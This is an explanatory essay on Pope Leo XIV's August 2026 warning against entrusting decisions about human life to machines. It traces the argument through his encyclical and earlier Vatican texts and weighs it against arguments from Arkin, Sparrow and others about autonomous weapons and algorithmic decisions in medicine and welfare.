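# Pope Leo XIV's warning against entrusting decisions about human life to AI

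## What the Pope said on 28 August 2026, and to whom

On Friday 28 August 2026, Pope Leo XIV received a group of civil servants and academics at the Vatican. They were members of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies how public offices work. He gave them a short address, mostly about artificial intelligence. Two sentences made news. In one, he asked whether people will be able to keep AI under control as it develops, or whether "humankind runs the risk of becoming a victim of its own inventions". In the other, he said it is a serious problem today that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". The Holy See Press Office published the full address in English in that day's bulletin (Leo XIV, 2026, *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*).

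A newsletter headline of the same day misreported the address as a demand that the world's governments stop. Some later accounts also misdated it to September.

Leo XIV, born Robert Francis Prevost, comes from Chicago and became the 267th pope in May 2025, according to the Vatican's entry on Leo XIV (2025). He is the first pope born in the United States. MercoPress' *The Pope says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that he also holds Peruvian nationality after decades as a missionary and as bishop of Chiclayo. He heads the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, which has diplomatic relations with states and takes part in international bodies. The Holy See is a member of the institute he addressed on 28 August.

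The Pope had set out his views on AI at length three months earlier in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, and JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* counts it among the most important teaching documents a pope can issue. It carries much more weight than a few minutes' speech to a visiting group. Leo signed this one on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the industrial revolution, and it was published on 25 May, as Omnes' *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026) reported. The encyclical also has a stricter rule about what machines may decide than anything the Pope told the institute.

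### The institute and its conference

The institute is based in Brussels. It was founded in 1930, in the aftermath of the great economic crisis, and works to help public authorities adapt how they govern to changing social needs, according to an EWTN News report in Gulf Coast Catholic, *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines*.

Its members came to the Vatican from a conference at Sapienza University of Rome. Leo called it "your annual conference", which was slightly loose, because the institute (IIAS) had scheduled its own 2026 conference for Seoul in November. According to IIAS, the Rome event was the annual conference of its European Group for Public Administration and drew 620 participants from 60 countries between 24 and 27 August. Fewer may have gone on to see the Pope.

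These are academic conferences. The one in Rome was the group's 51st, with nearly 900 submissions, a doctoral symposium and many study groups. Public servants attend, along with the scholars who train and advise them. Some of the institute's members are states, but people don't attend these conferences to commit governments to anything.

The full theme was "Public Governance for the Common Good: Human Intelligence Serving the Global Community". Noemi Rossi, who chaired the conference, explained it in her welcoming message on the page of EGPA, the European group. She wrote that governments rely more and more on algorithms and data, and that machines can support a decision but cannot replace human judgment, moral responsibility or shared deliberation about values. Human intelligence, she wrote, "remains irreplaceable". The Pope then applauded the meeting for reaffirming "the irreplaceable nature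 of human intelligence". He was to a fair extent agreeing with his guests, which the news reports mostly left out.

### The address in order

Leo began by describing the institute's mission in words he credited to Pius XII, who received an earlier congress of administrative scientists on 5 August 1950. In Leo's version, the mission is a constant appeal to the conscience of political authorities to adapt social life to the times. The official text rightly marks the reference "cf.", because the quotation is loose. Pius XII (1950), in *Aux participants au VIIIe Congrès international des sciences administratives*, was talking about his listeners' profession. He did not mention political authorities in that sentence, and he wanted to adapt the life of the State rather than social life.

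Another passage of the 1950 speech, which Leo did not use, would have suited his subject better. In it, Pius XII warned of the damage that would follow if pure technicians of organisation made the final decisions in affairs of state, and he wanted those decisions kept for people with experience and a courageous sense of responsibility. The two popes also had different worries, as Pius deplored a State that had grown too powerful, while Leo went on to describe one that cannot keep up with private companies.

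Leo then said that innovation in AI moves so fast that one has to ask whether people will be able to control the machines later on. He did not predict whether they would, or explain how they might lose control.

Leo then moved from questions to a complaint, stating as fact that people are handing "decisions concerning human life" to machines. He gave no example and named no country or type of system. The phrase might mean choices about who lives and who dies, in war or in a hospital. It might also include any decision that shapes how somebody lives, such as whether a family receives a benefit. Civil servants mostly make decisions of the second sort, which is some reason to read the phrase broadly, but Leo did not say which meaning he intended.

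He did not define "entrusted" either, and a good deal turns on that word. Two arrangements could fit it:

- Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding the individual case.
- Decision support means that a system recommends or ranks while a person formally decides.

The line between decision support and delegation can blur because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen is nominally using decision support but comes close to delegating the decision. In this report, human control means that a person understands what a system is doing, can change or stop it, and answers for the result. Accountability means being able to identify who must justify a decision, correct it and repair the harm. The military debate concerns autonomous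 weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss them in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Leo mentioned neither weapons nor the treaty on 28 August.

After calling the situation worrying, he told his listeners that their work can help leaders take decisions in this field for the good of humanity. He then repeated a sentence from paragraph 106 of the encyclical, which defends people who call for prudence, for rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". He said such people are not opposing progress but taking responsible care of the human family. In the encyclical, the sentence pushed back against executives who resist restrictions on AI development, according to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). It sounds more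 practical when said to administrators, since public offices decide whether to adopt a system and how quickly. The claim is still modest, because Leo defended calls for occasionally slower adoption, not slower research, and set no pace himself.

Leo XIV said it was important to establish an ethical framework to guide the use of AI tools. He regretted that these tools are in the hands of large economic and technological players and that the State "struggles to regulate" them. He said private interests must not come before the good of the human family. He named no company and did not say who should write the framework or whether it should have the force of law.

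He closed by encouraging the members to continue their research and look for ways to help public administration humanise digital technologies, "so that they may serve life and peace". He quoted his predecessor Francis, whose message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024 called for directing research towards peace and the common good. He also acknowledged that their mission was not easy and that they might sometimes give in to discouragement.

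### The language he spoke, and the translations

Leo probably gave the address in French, though the evidence is indirect. The Vatican's website offers it in French and Italian, and the Italian page, Leo XIV (2026), *Membri dell’“Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, keeps the institute's French name in its title. Pace (2026), in *Papa Leone XIV*, quoted the address in Italian on the same day, and his wording differs from the official Italian in almost every sentence, as one would expect if two people had translated it separately from another language.

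At least three English versions of the Pope's remarks are in circulation. The press office has one, and MercoPress printed another. Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, used a third, in which the question is whether "we will be able to control these machines". Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo* (2026) reposted the Vatican News report, and the EWTN story has nearly the same quotations. Most of the differences between the versions are trivial, such as "humanity" for "humankind", but two affect the meaning.

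The first is the verb "regulate", where the official Italian has *controllare*, to control. MercoPress likewise wrote that the State "finds it hard to control" the tools. Controlling is broader than regulating, which means making and enforcing rules. The Italian also uses *controllare* in the earlier question about the machines, so humanity losing control and the State losing control sound like the same worry, a connection that a reader of the official English would not notice.

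The other concerns what the State cannot control. In both official texts it is the tools, while the clause in Pace's Italian reads more naturally as referring to the companies. A single word in any of these versions is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The reports also differ on the room. The official Italian text places the audience in the Hall of Benediction, while MercoPress put it in the Clementine Hall, where the Pope had spoken about AI a week earlier. The most likely explanation is a mix-up between the two events.

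### "To the World's Governments"

The phrase comes from Christopher Hale, whom Gioino (2026) describes in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* as a political consultant who founded the newsletter Letters from Leo. On 28 August, Hale (2026) published *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments*, a post whose headline continues "Stop Entrusting Human Lives to Artificial Intelligence".

That headline describes an order to governments, but the Pope was making a complaint to a scholarly institute. The article is more accurate. Hale named the institute, described its members correctly, placed them in the right hall and quoted the two sentences from the Vatican News version. His subheading is also closer to the address, since it gives the Pope's "homework assignment" as humanising the machines.

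The official text does not command governments or anyone else to stop. It mentions governments in two ways, as leaders whom the institute's members may help to decide well, and as a State that has trouble regulating. Hale's reading still has some merit, because a pope who calls a practice a serious problem presumably wants less of it, and governments are among those who could act. But whatever the Pope wanted from governments on 28 August, he was asking for it through the people who advise them.

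Other editors stayed closer to the text. Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*, published on 29 August, led with the praise and put the warning second. Gulf Coast Catholic said the Pope warned against entrusting such decisions to machines, which is also an inference, though a small one.

The press office bulletin is dated 28 August, and *L'Osservatore Romano*, the Vatican's newspaper, printed the address on page 2 of that day's edition, so accounts that put the warning in September 2026 are mistaken.

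### The first warning, on 21 August

Hale also called the address Leo's "second AI warning in a week", and about that he was right. The first was on Friday 21 August, to the International Catholic Legislators Network, which El Pregonero's *El mundo no necesita una inteligencia artificial que disminuya la humanidad* (2026) describes as an initiative of 2010 to connect Christian legislators. Some two hundred of them had come to Rome for the network's 17th annual meeting, and Leo spoke to them in English, as AgenSIR's *il mondo non ha bisogno di un’intelligenza artificiale che diminuisca l’umanità* (2026) noted. (He made a further appeal on 30 October, to a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life, in Leo XIV (2026), *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*.)

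This was the fuller of the two August speeches. In Leo XIV (2026), *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, the Pope argued that every technical achievement raises the question of what people ought to do as well as what they can do. He saw "a subtle form of domination" already at work in algorithms that decide who is seen and who stays invisible, platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and employers' systems that put optimisation ahead of workers' dignity. He also feared a new dependence of poorer nations on richer ones for technology, and warned that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism".

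The Pope spoke at length about the family, which he called the first school of humanity because people learn there to trust before they calculate. He said AI could weaken the family if simulations replace real relationships, if a stream of content distorts what young people want, or if economic models leave families insecure. He asked the legislators for policies that support marriage, parents and the young.

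Little of this was new, as Hale had noted. He told Gioino that nobody reads a 200-page encyclical and that popes tend to highlight different parts of one over the following weeks and months. Leo's references support this, since he cited numbered paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* for most of his claims about AI, from the Tower of Babel near its beginning to colonialism in paragraphs 178 and 179.

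The 21 August speech is also a better guide to what Leo wants from people with public power, because he was addressing legislators. He told them that their task is "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He said good laws should encourage scientific creativity while protecting fundamental rights, privacy and users who might otherwise be exploited. He asked for transparency, and for oversight at local, national and international level, so that no single ideology or interest dictates the values built into AI systems.

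Leo XIV drew on paragraph 106 of the encyclical, and would do so again a week later. He used its sentence on robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and a political system "that does not abdicate its responsibility" with the legislators, and its sentence about a slower pace with the administrators, who apply laws but do not make them.

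## Why the Pope holds that a machine may not decide about a life

On 28 August Leo told the administrators that it is a serious problem that people entrust decisions about human life to machines, but he did not explain why. He had given his reasons in May, in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Some are in paragraphs 99 and 102 to 106, on what AI is and how it enters ordinary life, and the rest are in paragraphs 197 to 200, on war. In the passage on war he also wrote that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems" (n. 198).

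He did not repeat that sentence in August. It may cover fewer decisions than his complaint to the institute, but it forbids them outright.

### The argument in five steps

Popes do not write encyclicals as proofs, but this argument goes into numbered steps without much strain:

1. An AI system imitates functions of human intelligence, but it has no conscience and bears no responsibility (n. 99).
2. Moral judgment needs conscience, responsibility and recognition of the other as a person (n. 198).
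3. So an AI system cannot make a moral judgment.
4. Whoever makes a lethal or otherwise irreversible decision about a person has to make a moral judgment.
5. So nobody may entrust such a decision to an AI system (n. 198).

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. Without it, a reader could agree that machines cannot judge morally and still see no harm in letting them decide, much as towns let traffic lights decide who waits.

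The least familiar item in step 2 is recognition of the other as a person, which means seeing a stranger as someone with a life of their own and not just as a member of a category such as "combatant" or "high-cost patient". Software can sort people into categories very accurately, but if Leo is right, sorting them does not amount to recognising them as persons, however accurate it becomes.

None of the steps depends on how capable AI is. Step 1 is argued more fully in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence belongs to a being with a body, relationships and a heart open to truth and goodness, and is not primarily about completing tasks (n. 33). It holds that only the human, not the machine, is "truly a moral agent", someone who acts freely and accepts the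 consequences (n. 39). In a footnote, it adds that even artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass people in every area, would remain functional in nature, however intelligent it appeared. Critics of step 1 therefore have to dispute its philosophy, because no improvement in AI's performance could refute it.

### The rules for war

Leo then turned from the principle to its use in war. In paragraph 199 he gave three criteria for judging the military use of AI:

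- Responsibility: a person has to answer for what a weapon does.
- Time for judgment: the people who decide need long enough to think.
- Protection of civilians.

The criterion of time may matter most in practice. Armies want automation largely because it is fast, and a commander who has to leave time for judgment gives up some of that speed. The criterion also rules out arrangements that look acceptable on paper, such as one in which an officer has formal authority and responsibility for every strike but only four seconds to judge it.

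Paragraph 200 sets three requirements that are closer to what a government could write into law or a procurement contract. Decisions must be traceable, lethal force must stay under human control, and states must have an international framework. Traceability supports the criterion of responsibility because, after a strike on the wrong house, investigators can hold somebody to account only if they can reconstruct who decided what, and on what information. A country that restrains itself alone may fear losing to one that does not, and the international framework addresses that fear.

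### The weaker rule for jobs, credit and public services

In paragraphs 102 to 106, Leo discussed systems that affect who gets a job, a loan or a public service. He did not forbid them, but he asked that people be able to appeal, that somebody be accountable for the result, and that societies adopt them more slowly where prudence calls for it.

These conditions allow a good deal of delegation. A bank could let a system refuse a loan without anyone looking at the file, as long as the applicant could contest the refusal and the bank took responsibility for it. The rule for lethal decisions is much stricter, which seems odd at first. If a machine cannot make a moral judgment, it cannot make one about a loan either, and refusing a loan can do a family real harm.

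The likeliest explanation is that both rules rest on the same idea, that a person's judgment has to come in time to change the result. For most decisions, an appeal after the machine has acted is early enough. An applicant whom the system refused a loan in March may still get it in April. But an appeal cannot help a man whom a drone has killed, so on this reading a person has to judge before any irreversible decision is carried out. Leo did not put it that way, but it explains why reversibility marks the boundary between the two rules.

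It also affects how good an appeal must be. If the appeal takes eight months and the family loses its home in three, the judgment comes too late. An appeal that ends with the same system running again on the same data is also inadequate. An official who wants to rely on the weaker rule must therefore check how appeals work in his own office and whether the people who need them learn that they exist.

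### What Leo inherited

Much of this is older than Leo's papacy. The oldest part is a warning from Paul VI, which Leo uses in paragraph 94, that the most extraordinary scientific, technical and economic advances "will in the long run go against man" unless moral and social progress accompanies them. Paul VI (1970), in *Visit of Pope Paul VI to the FAO*, gave this warning to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on its 25th anniversary, just after describing polluted air, rivers and oceans and the risk of an ecological catastrophe. He told the delegates that man had taken millennia to learn to dominate nature and now had to "dominate his domination".

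In August, Leo asked whether humankind might become a victim of its own inventions. His question recognisably derives from Paul VI's warning that progress would harm people because their conduct had not kept up with their power. Leo also asked whether those inventions might escape human control, a possibility Paul VI did not raise.

Most of the argument about decisions comes from Francis. On 14 June 2024 he addressed G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He read only part of his five-page speech because speaking time was limited, but the full text went into the official record, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) article *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*.

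Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine chooses when it picks one of several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can both choose and decide, and Francis described deciding as more strategic and as requiring a practical evaluation. He linked deciding to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", even when the matter is dramatic and urgent. On weapons, he said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use.

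Francis also gave the leaders a civilian example, which Leo did not do in August. When deciding on home confinement, some judges use programs that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Francis said that such a program may draw on data about a prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and that an unpaid parking fine from years ago may count against the prisoner. Although the judge formally decides, Francis saw a risk of "de facto delegating to a machine the last word concerning a person's future".

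Seven months later the Vatican repeated much of this in *Antiqua et Nova*, often word for word, and made it more specific. The two departments wrote that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment (n. 100), which is close to steps 1 to 3 above. They added that such weapons make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort (n. 99). In medicine, they wrote that treatment decisions "should never be delegated to AI" (n. 74). They asked only for caution about scoring people by their past behaviour (n. 94).

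### What Leo added

Leo's main addition is the word "irreversible." Francis had left a very broad principle, that decisions must always be left to people, and a narrow ban that covered weapons. Taken literally, the principle would cover every automatic loan refusal, and no government takes it that way. Leo's rule is narrower than the principle but reaches beyond weapons. The note had already gone beyond weapons, but only by naming medicine, while Leo's criterion can apply to decisions in any field.

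He also added practical tests of traceable decisions, time for judgment and the possibility of appeal. A defence ministry could claim after a few meetings to have met the note's requirement of "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" in warfare (n. 103), but it would find traceable decisions and time for judgment harder to fake. The possibility of appeal also seems to be new, since the note's paragraphs on accountability (nn. 44 and 46) concern who bears responsibility and give the affected person no way to challenge a decision.

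### A drone that picks its own target

Suppose an army sends a drone over a road to destroy enemy vehicles. The drone's software picks out a truck, classifies it as military and attacks it before anyone on the army's side has seen it.

Leo forbids this outright because the army has entrusted a lethal decision to an artificial system. Paragraph 198 applies whether or not the truck was really military. Francis would have reached the same answer, which also follows from the 2025 note.

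The commander who chose the road, the hour and the type of vehicle made a moral judgment and can answer for it, so an officer might argue that a person did decide. But the commander's judgment concerned a kind of vehicle, before anyone knew who would be driving. If moral judgment requires recognizing the other as a person, as in step 2, then nobody has made one about the people in this truck.

If the drone instead sends a picture to an operator, who studies it and orders the strike, the system provides decision support. Leo's prohibition no longer applies, but all the criteria and requirements in paragraphs 199 and 200 still do. An operator with a queue of pictures and a few seconds for each would fail the criterion of time.

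In paragraph 198, "irreversible" has to mean irreversible for some person. A system that shoots down incoming missiles destroys things permanently without human approval, but nobody is aboard a missile, and the paragraph cannot reasonably be read as protecting the missile itself.

### An insurer's system that ends care

For example, a stroke patient's insurer might use a system that predicts how long patients like her need to stay in a rehabilitation clinic. The insurer might then stop paying for her care when the predicted stay ends, even though none of its doctors has read her file.

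The two Vatican documents differ on this case. It looks fairly easy under the 2025 note, in which the Vatican held that decisions on treatment must stay with people, whether or not anyone could reverse them. The Vatican also rejected the use of AI to settle who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency" (n. 75). The insurer would say that it decides about payment, while her doctors remain free to treat her, but that distinction makes little difference to a patient who cannot pay the bill herself. The insurer's better defence is that the note's sentence on delegation concerns the duties of medical professionals, and the insurer may not be one.

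Under the encyclical, whether an insurer may let a machine end a patient's care depends on what happens to her next. If she wins an appeal within two days and never leaves the clinic, she has lost little, and the conditions in paragraphs 102 to 106 may be enough. If she goes home, falls and never walks again, the decision was irreversible, and Leo forbids entrusting it to a machine. But the insurer has to choose its procedure before it knows which of these will happen, so it should go by the risk. A person should decide whenever ending care carries a serious chance of death or permanent harm.

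The company could avoid most of the difficulty by letting the system approve more care by itself but requiring a clinician to decide every proposed refusal. A mistaken approval costs money, which the company can bear. Some people would still object, because money spent on one patient is not available for another, but this would keep the machine from making the decisions that most worried Leo.

### A benefits system that stops a payment

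The third case is closest to the work of the people Leo met in August. A welfare office runs a program that compares claimants' records with tax data. When the figures do not match, the program stops the payment and sends a letter.

Leo appears to allow a program to decide a claimant's payments under certain conditions, since the office can restore a payment stopped in error and send the arrears. The claimant must be able to appeal, someone in the office must answer for the error, and the office should not have rushed the program into use.

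But arrears only make up for the lost money. A claimant with savings will be annoyed for a month. Another, with none, may miss the rent and lose her flat, and paying the arrears later does not give it back. The same decision is therefore reversible for one person and possibly not for the other, and the program does not distinguish between them. An office could partly address this by continuing to pay until the appeal is over. For claimants who appealed, payments would then stop only after a person had reviewed the decision.

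It also matters why the program stops the payment. A mismatch in declared income is a fact that someone can check, but a prediction that the claimant is the sort of person who commits fraud falls under the note's warning about judging people by their past. There the departments quoted a fear that algorithms could exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness" and the hope that people can change (n. 94), but they asked for caution in such cases, not a ban.

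### How far "irreversible" reaches

The scope of Leo's rule depends on the word "irreversible", which has at least two plausible meanings. A decision might be irreversible because nobody can revoke it, or because nobody can repair the harm it does. Hardly any administrative decision would meet the first definition, since offices can revoke nearly everything they do. The second would cover evictions, many refusals of medical care, some deportations and perhaps long prison terms. On the widest reading, every decision is irreversible because nobody gets back the months spent waiting. Leo clearly did not intend that reading, which would bar machines from every decision.

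The wording favours a fairly narrow reading of "irreversible". The phrase "lethal or otherwise irreversible" makes killing the main example, which suggests that the other decisions should be comparably grave. The sentence also appears among the paragraphs on war, while jobs, credit and public services are covered separately, under a less strict rule. Leo discusses public services in terms of appeals, which he would hardly have done if he thought that stopping a benefit was normally irreversible.

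However, the Pope wrote "decisions" and "artificial systems" rather than "attacks" and "weapons", and the argument behind the sentence does not mention war either. So the prohibition probably covers a few of the gravest civil decisions, such as withdrawing life support, but probably not the ordinary business of a welfare office. Careful readers of the encyclical could disagree about the many cases in between, including that of the stroke patient.

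### Whether conscience matters if the machine does better

Step 4 is the weakest point of the argument. If a system killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, or wrongly cut off fewer patients than claims staff do, the people it spared would have little reason to mind that it had no conscience. Catholic teaching contains several replies, some better than others.

Francis told the G7 that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes, and many moral philosophers would agree. But this alone does not explain why a machine may not decide about a life. Saving lives is itself one of the values at stake, so someone still has to name the duty that outweighs it.

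The difficulty of assigning responsibility is a serious practical problem, but it is a poor basis for a prohibition, because a legislature can make whoever deploys the system liable. In a 2025 note, the Vatican pointed out that when a system learns and its workings are obscure, it is hard to determine who is responsible for a bad result (n. 44). But the Vatican also wrote there that people who use AI and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated" (n. 46). If so, a commander could answer for his drone much as he answers for a minefield.

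The argument from mercy is somewhat stronger. A soldier may hold his fire because the armed figure in front of him looks about fifteen, and an official may overlook a missed appointment after hearing that it clashed with a funeral. A rule-bound system would do neither unless someone had anticipated the case. But this argument is partly about results, since mercy affects who survives and who gets paid. People also depart from the rules out of spite or fatigue. Researchers could measure whether human discretion does more good than harm, and the results might not support the Vatican's position.

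The remaining reply is based on recognition. The idea would be that before anyone kills a man, they owe it to him that some person has considered him and judged that it must be done. This is the only one of the replies that would hold even against a machine that made no mistakes, and Leo's absolute wording makes most sense if he had something like it in mind.

The argument also has a weakness, because human beings often kill without recognising their victims. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates recognises nobody. The Vatican conceded something similar when it quoted Francis, who thought remote-controlled weapons had led to a more "cold and detached" approach to war (n. 99). A defender of Leo can say that the crew were at least capable of recognising their victims, and that others can condemn and correct their failure as a moral fault, whereas a machine lacks the capacity altogether.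 That reply seems right, but it will not persuade a reader who thinks that the number of deaths settles the matter, and Leo offered no figure at which the lives saved would outweigh the duty.

A smaller problem is that step 4 is too broad. The defibrillator on a station wall analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and gives a shock only if it finds a rhythm that a shock can treat. The person's life may depend on the result, and the bystander holding the pads usually cannot tell whether the machine is right. Almost nobody objects, and the reason must be that no moral judgment is needed. Everybody wants the patient to live, and doctors settled long ago which rhythms to shock. Step 4 is more convincing if it covers only decisions in which somebody's life or basic interests have to be weighed against something else, such as military advantage, cost or a suspicion of fraud. That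 would still include the drone and the insurer, but it is narrower than the wording of paragraph 198, which could be read literally as ruling out the defibrillator.

One can also doubt step 1, since some philosophers would not rule out a machine with a conscience. But Leo's conclusion would still follow even without step 1, as long as nobody can show that any existing system has a conscience and no system can be made to answer to a victim's family.

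### Whether the prohibition goes further than the requirements

Paragraphs 198 and 200 set slightly different requirements. An operator might watch a dozen armed drones on a screen as they find their own targets and attack them unless he calls them off. He understands how they work, can stop any of them, and will answer for the outcome, so the force is under human control in a reasonable sense. The software logs everything. If a treaty also permits such weapons, his army would meet all three requirements in paragraph 200.

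A drone strike still breaks the rule in paragraph 198 if the drone decided to kill and the operator merely did not prevent it. The requirement of human control also applies only to lethal force, so it does not cover decisions that are irreversible but not lethal.

One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to use paragraph 200 to interpret paragraph 198. "Entrusting" a decision would then mean giving up control over it, and the supervised drones would be acceptable. The other way is to treat paragraph 198 as the moral rule and paragraph 200 as the minimum that governments should secure while they argue about the rest.

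The second reading is more persuasive. In paragraph 199 Leo asked for time for judgment, which a man watching a dozen drones does not have. Francis had also treated human control as a first step, telling the G7 that the effort to ban autonomous weapons "starts from" a commitment to greater human control. The best evidence against this reading is that Leo required an international framework in paragraph 200, where it would have been natural to demand a ban. Such a framework might contain a ban or something much looser. A government could therefore accept everything in paragraph 200, buy the supervised drones, and cite the encyclical to defend the purchase.

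## The case for giving machines a larger part

Some people think the army should buy those drones and dismiss the operator as well. They believe decisions should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes, and that if this is a machine, a human supervisor mostly gets in the way. Judging by the rules governments have written, a more common view is that machines may advise, or even act alone within set limits, as long as people stay in control.

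### Arkin's robot soldier

The best-known argument for letting machines decide in war comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he compared real soldiers unfavorably with robots, citing a US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating non-combatants, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

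Arkin gave several reasons why a robot might behave better. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even at the risk of being destroyed. It feels no fear or anger and does not seek revenge for dead friends. It should also be less prone to "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack.

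He also sketched how such a robot would work. Before it fired, software he called an ethical governor would check the proposed attack against the laws of war and the orders for that mission, and would block the attack if it violated either. The robot could also monitor the human soldiers beside it and report any crimes they committed.

Arkin argued that if a robot would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, an army that cares about civilians should use it. He did not claim that anyone had built such a robot, and he supported a moratorium on deployment until robots could meet that standard. He expected them to work alongside soldiers in narrow tasks such as clearing buildings or countering snipers.

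The condition is harder to meet than the survey suggests. The survey measured misconduct, but soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, because the intelligence was wrong or a farmer was carrying a rifle. A robot without emotions would attack the same house if it had the same bad intelligence. The governor also depends on whoever writes its rules. An army that wanted a massacre could leave the check out, and its robots would carry out an order that some soldiers would refuse.

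### Speed and lost signals

Military planners base their case for automation more on the lack of time than on ethics. A warship facing thirty missiles may have under a minute to respond, which is too short for any crew to study each target. Navies have therefore used automatic defences for decades, and few people object.

Jamming is another argument for giving machines a larger part. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine have become good at cutting it. A drone that loses its link will turn back, crash or continue without a pilot, so engineers on both sides have written software that keeps it on target for the last stretch of the flight.

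Jamming is a good reason to let a machine finish an attack that a person has chosen, but a much weaker reason to let it look for another target if the first has gone. People who cite jamming in favour of autonomous weapons often fail to distinguish between the two.

Another reason is the fear of being slower than the enemy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It orders American forces to adopt AI faster and promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", which is roughly what Arkin hoped for. The Pentagon had already approved a new targeting doctrine in April that opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone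 révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

An argument from competition has no natural stopping point. If one side removes its human operators because the other might, the other has the same reason to remove its own, and neither gains an advantage.

### The patients a hospital would lose

In medicine, the argument is easier to accept because everyone involved wants the patient to live. In a hypothetical example, doctors miss a dangerous infection in 8% of the patients who have it, and a program misses it in 5%. A hospital that sees 2,000 patients with the infection would miss 60 more cases if it refused to use the program.

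In 1996, well before modern AI, the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl reviewed comparisons between expert judgment and simple statistical formulas. They found that the formulas usually did as well or better, and concluded that it is unethical to use the less accurate method on people when a more accurate one is available.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the lawyer Cass Sunstein also argued, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), that machines are easier to inspect than people. A human decision-maker can hide a prejudice or be unaware of it. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact in an application, run it again and see whether the answer changes. They stressed that this works only if the law gives investigators access to the algorithm and its data.

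None of this shows that the machine should decide alone. A hospital could give the program's answer to the doctor, and if the pair then missed only 3%, the aim of saving lives would favour keeping the doctor. But if doctors often overruled the program when it was right, and the pair missed 6%, human control would mean 20 more missed infections among the 2,000 patients. Anyone who still insists on a doctor's decision has to explain why it justifies those missed infections. The Vatican insisted on a doctor's decision in its 2025 note, but gave no figure for how many missed infections that would justify.

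Claiming that a machine makes fewer errors also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Laboratory tests can show whether a patient had an infection, but no test can show whether a commander was right to put four civilians at risk to destroy a radar, because reasonable people weigh the two differently. The case for the more accurate machine is therefore strongest on questions of fact, and has little bearing on decisions that weigh a person's life against something else.

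### Sparrow's question about blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different difficulty in his article *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, he would be a war criminal. Sparrow asked who the criminal is when there is no pilot, and went through the candidates:

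- The programmers could not foresee everything the system would do, and may have warned the army of this.
- The commander ordered the mission, but did not order this attack and could not have predicted it.
- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish a machine in any sense that matters.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape an adult's control but not responsible enough to blame. He held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concluded that using these weapons at all would be wrong.

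A law that makes the commander liable only partly answers Sparrow's objection. It gives prosecutors someone to charge, but his objection was about fairness, and it is unfair to convict someone of a crime he neither intended nor could have foreseen.

A better answer is that the gap in responsibility is smaller than Sparrow suggested. A commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour he cannot predict is reckless, and courts punish recklessness. That leaves the cases in which everybody took proper care and the machine still did something terrible. Wars already cause such deaths, as when a well-maintained missile fails in flight and lands on a school. Sparrow could reply that a machine that picks out its victims is different from a missile that malfunctions, and many people would agree.

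If robots killed 50 civilians with nobody to blame, and soldiers would have killed 80 with somebody to blame for each, Arkin's reasoning would favour the robots and Sparrow's would not. Most civilians would presumably prefer the war with 50 deaths. Sparrow later looked for a stronger argument, and in *Robots and Respect* (2016) he considered whether killing by machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity, which is close to the idea of recognition in Leo's argument.

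### A lower error rate can still produce more wrongs

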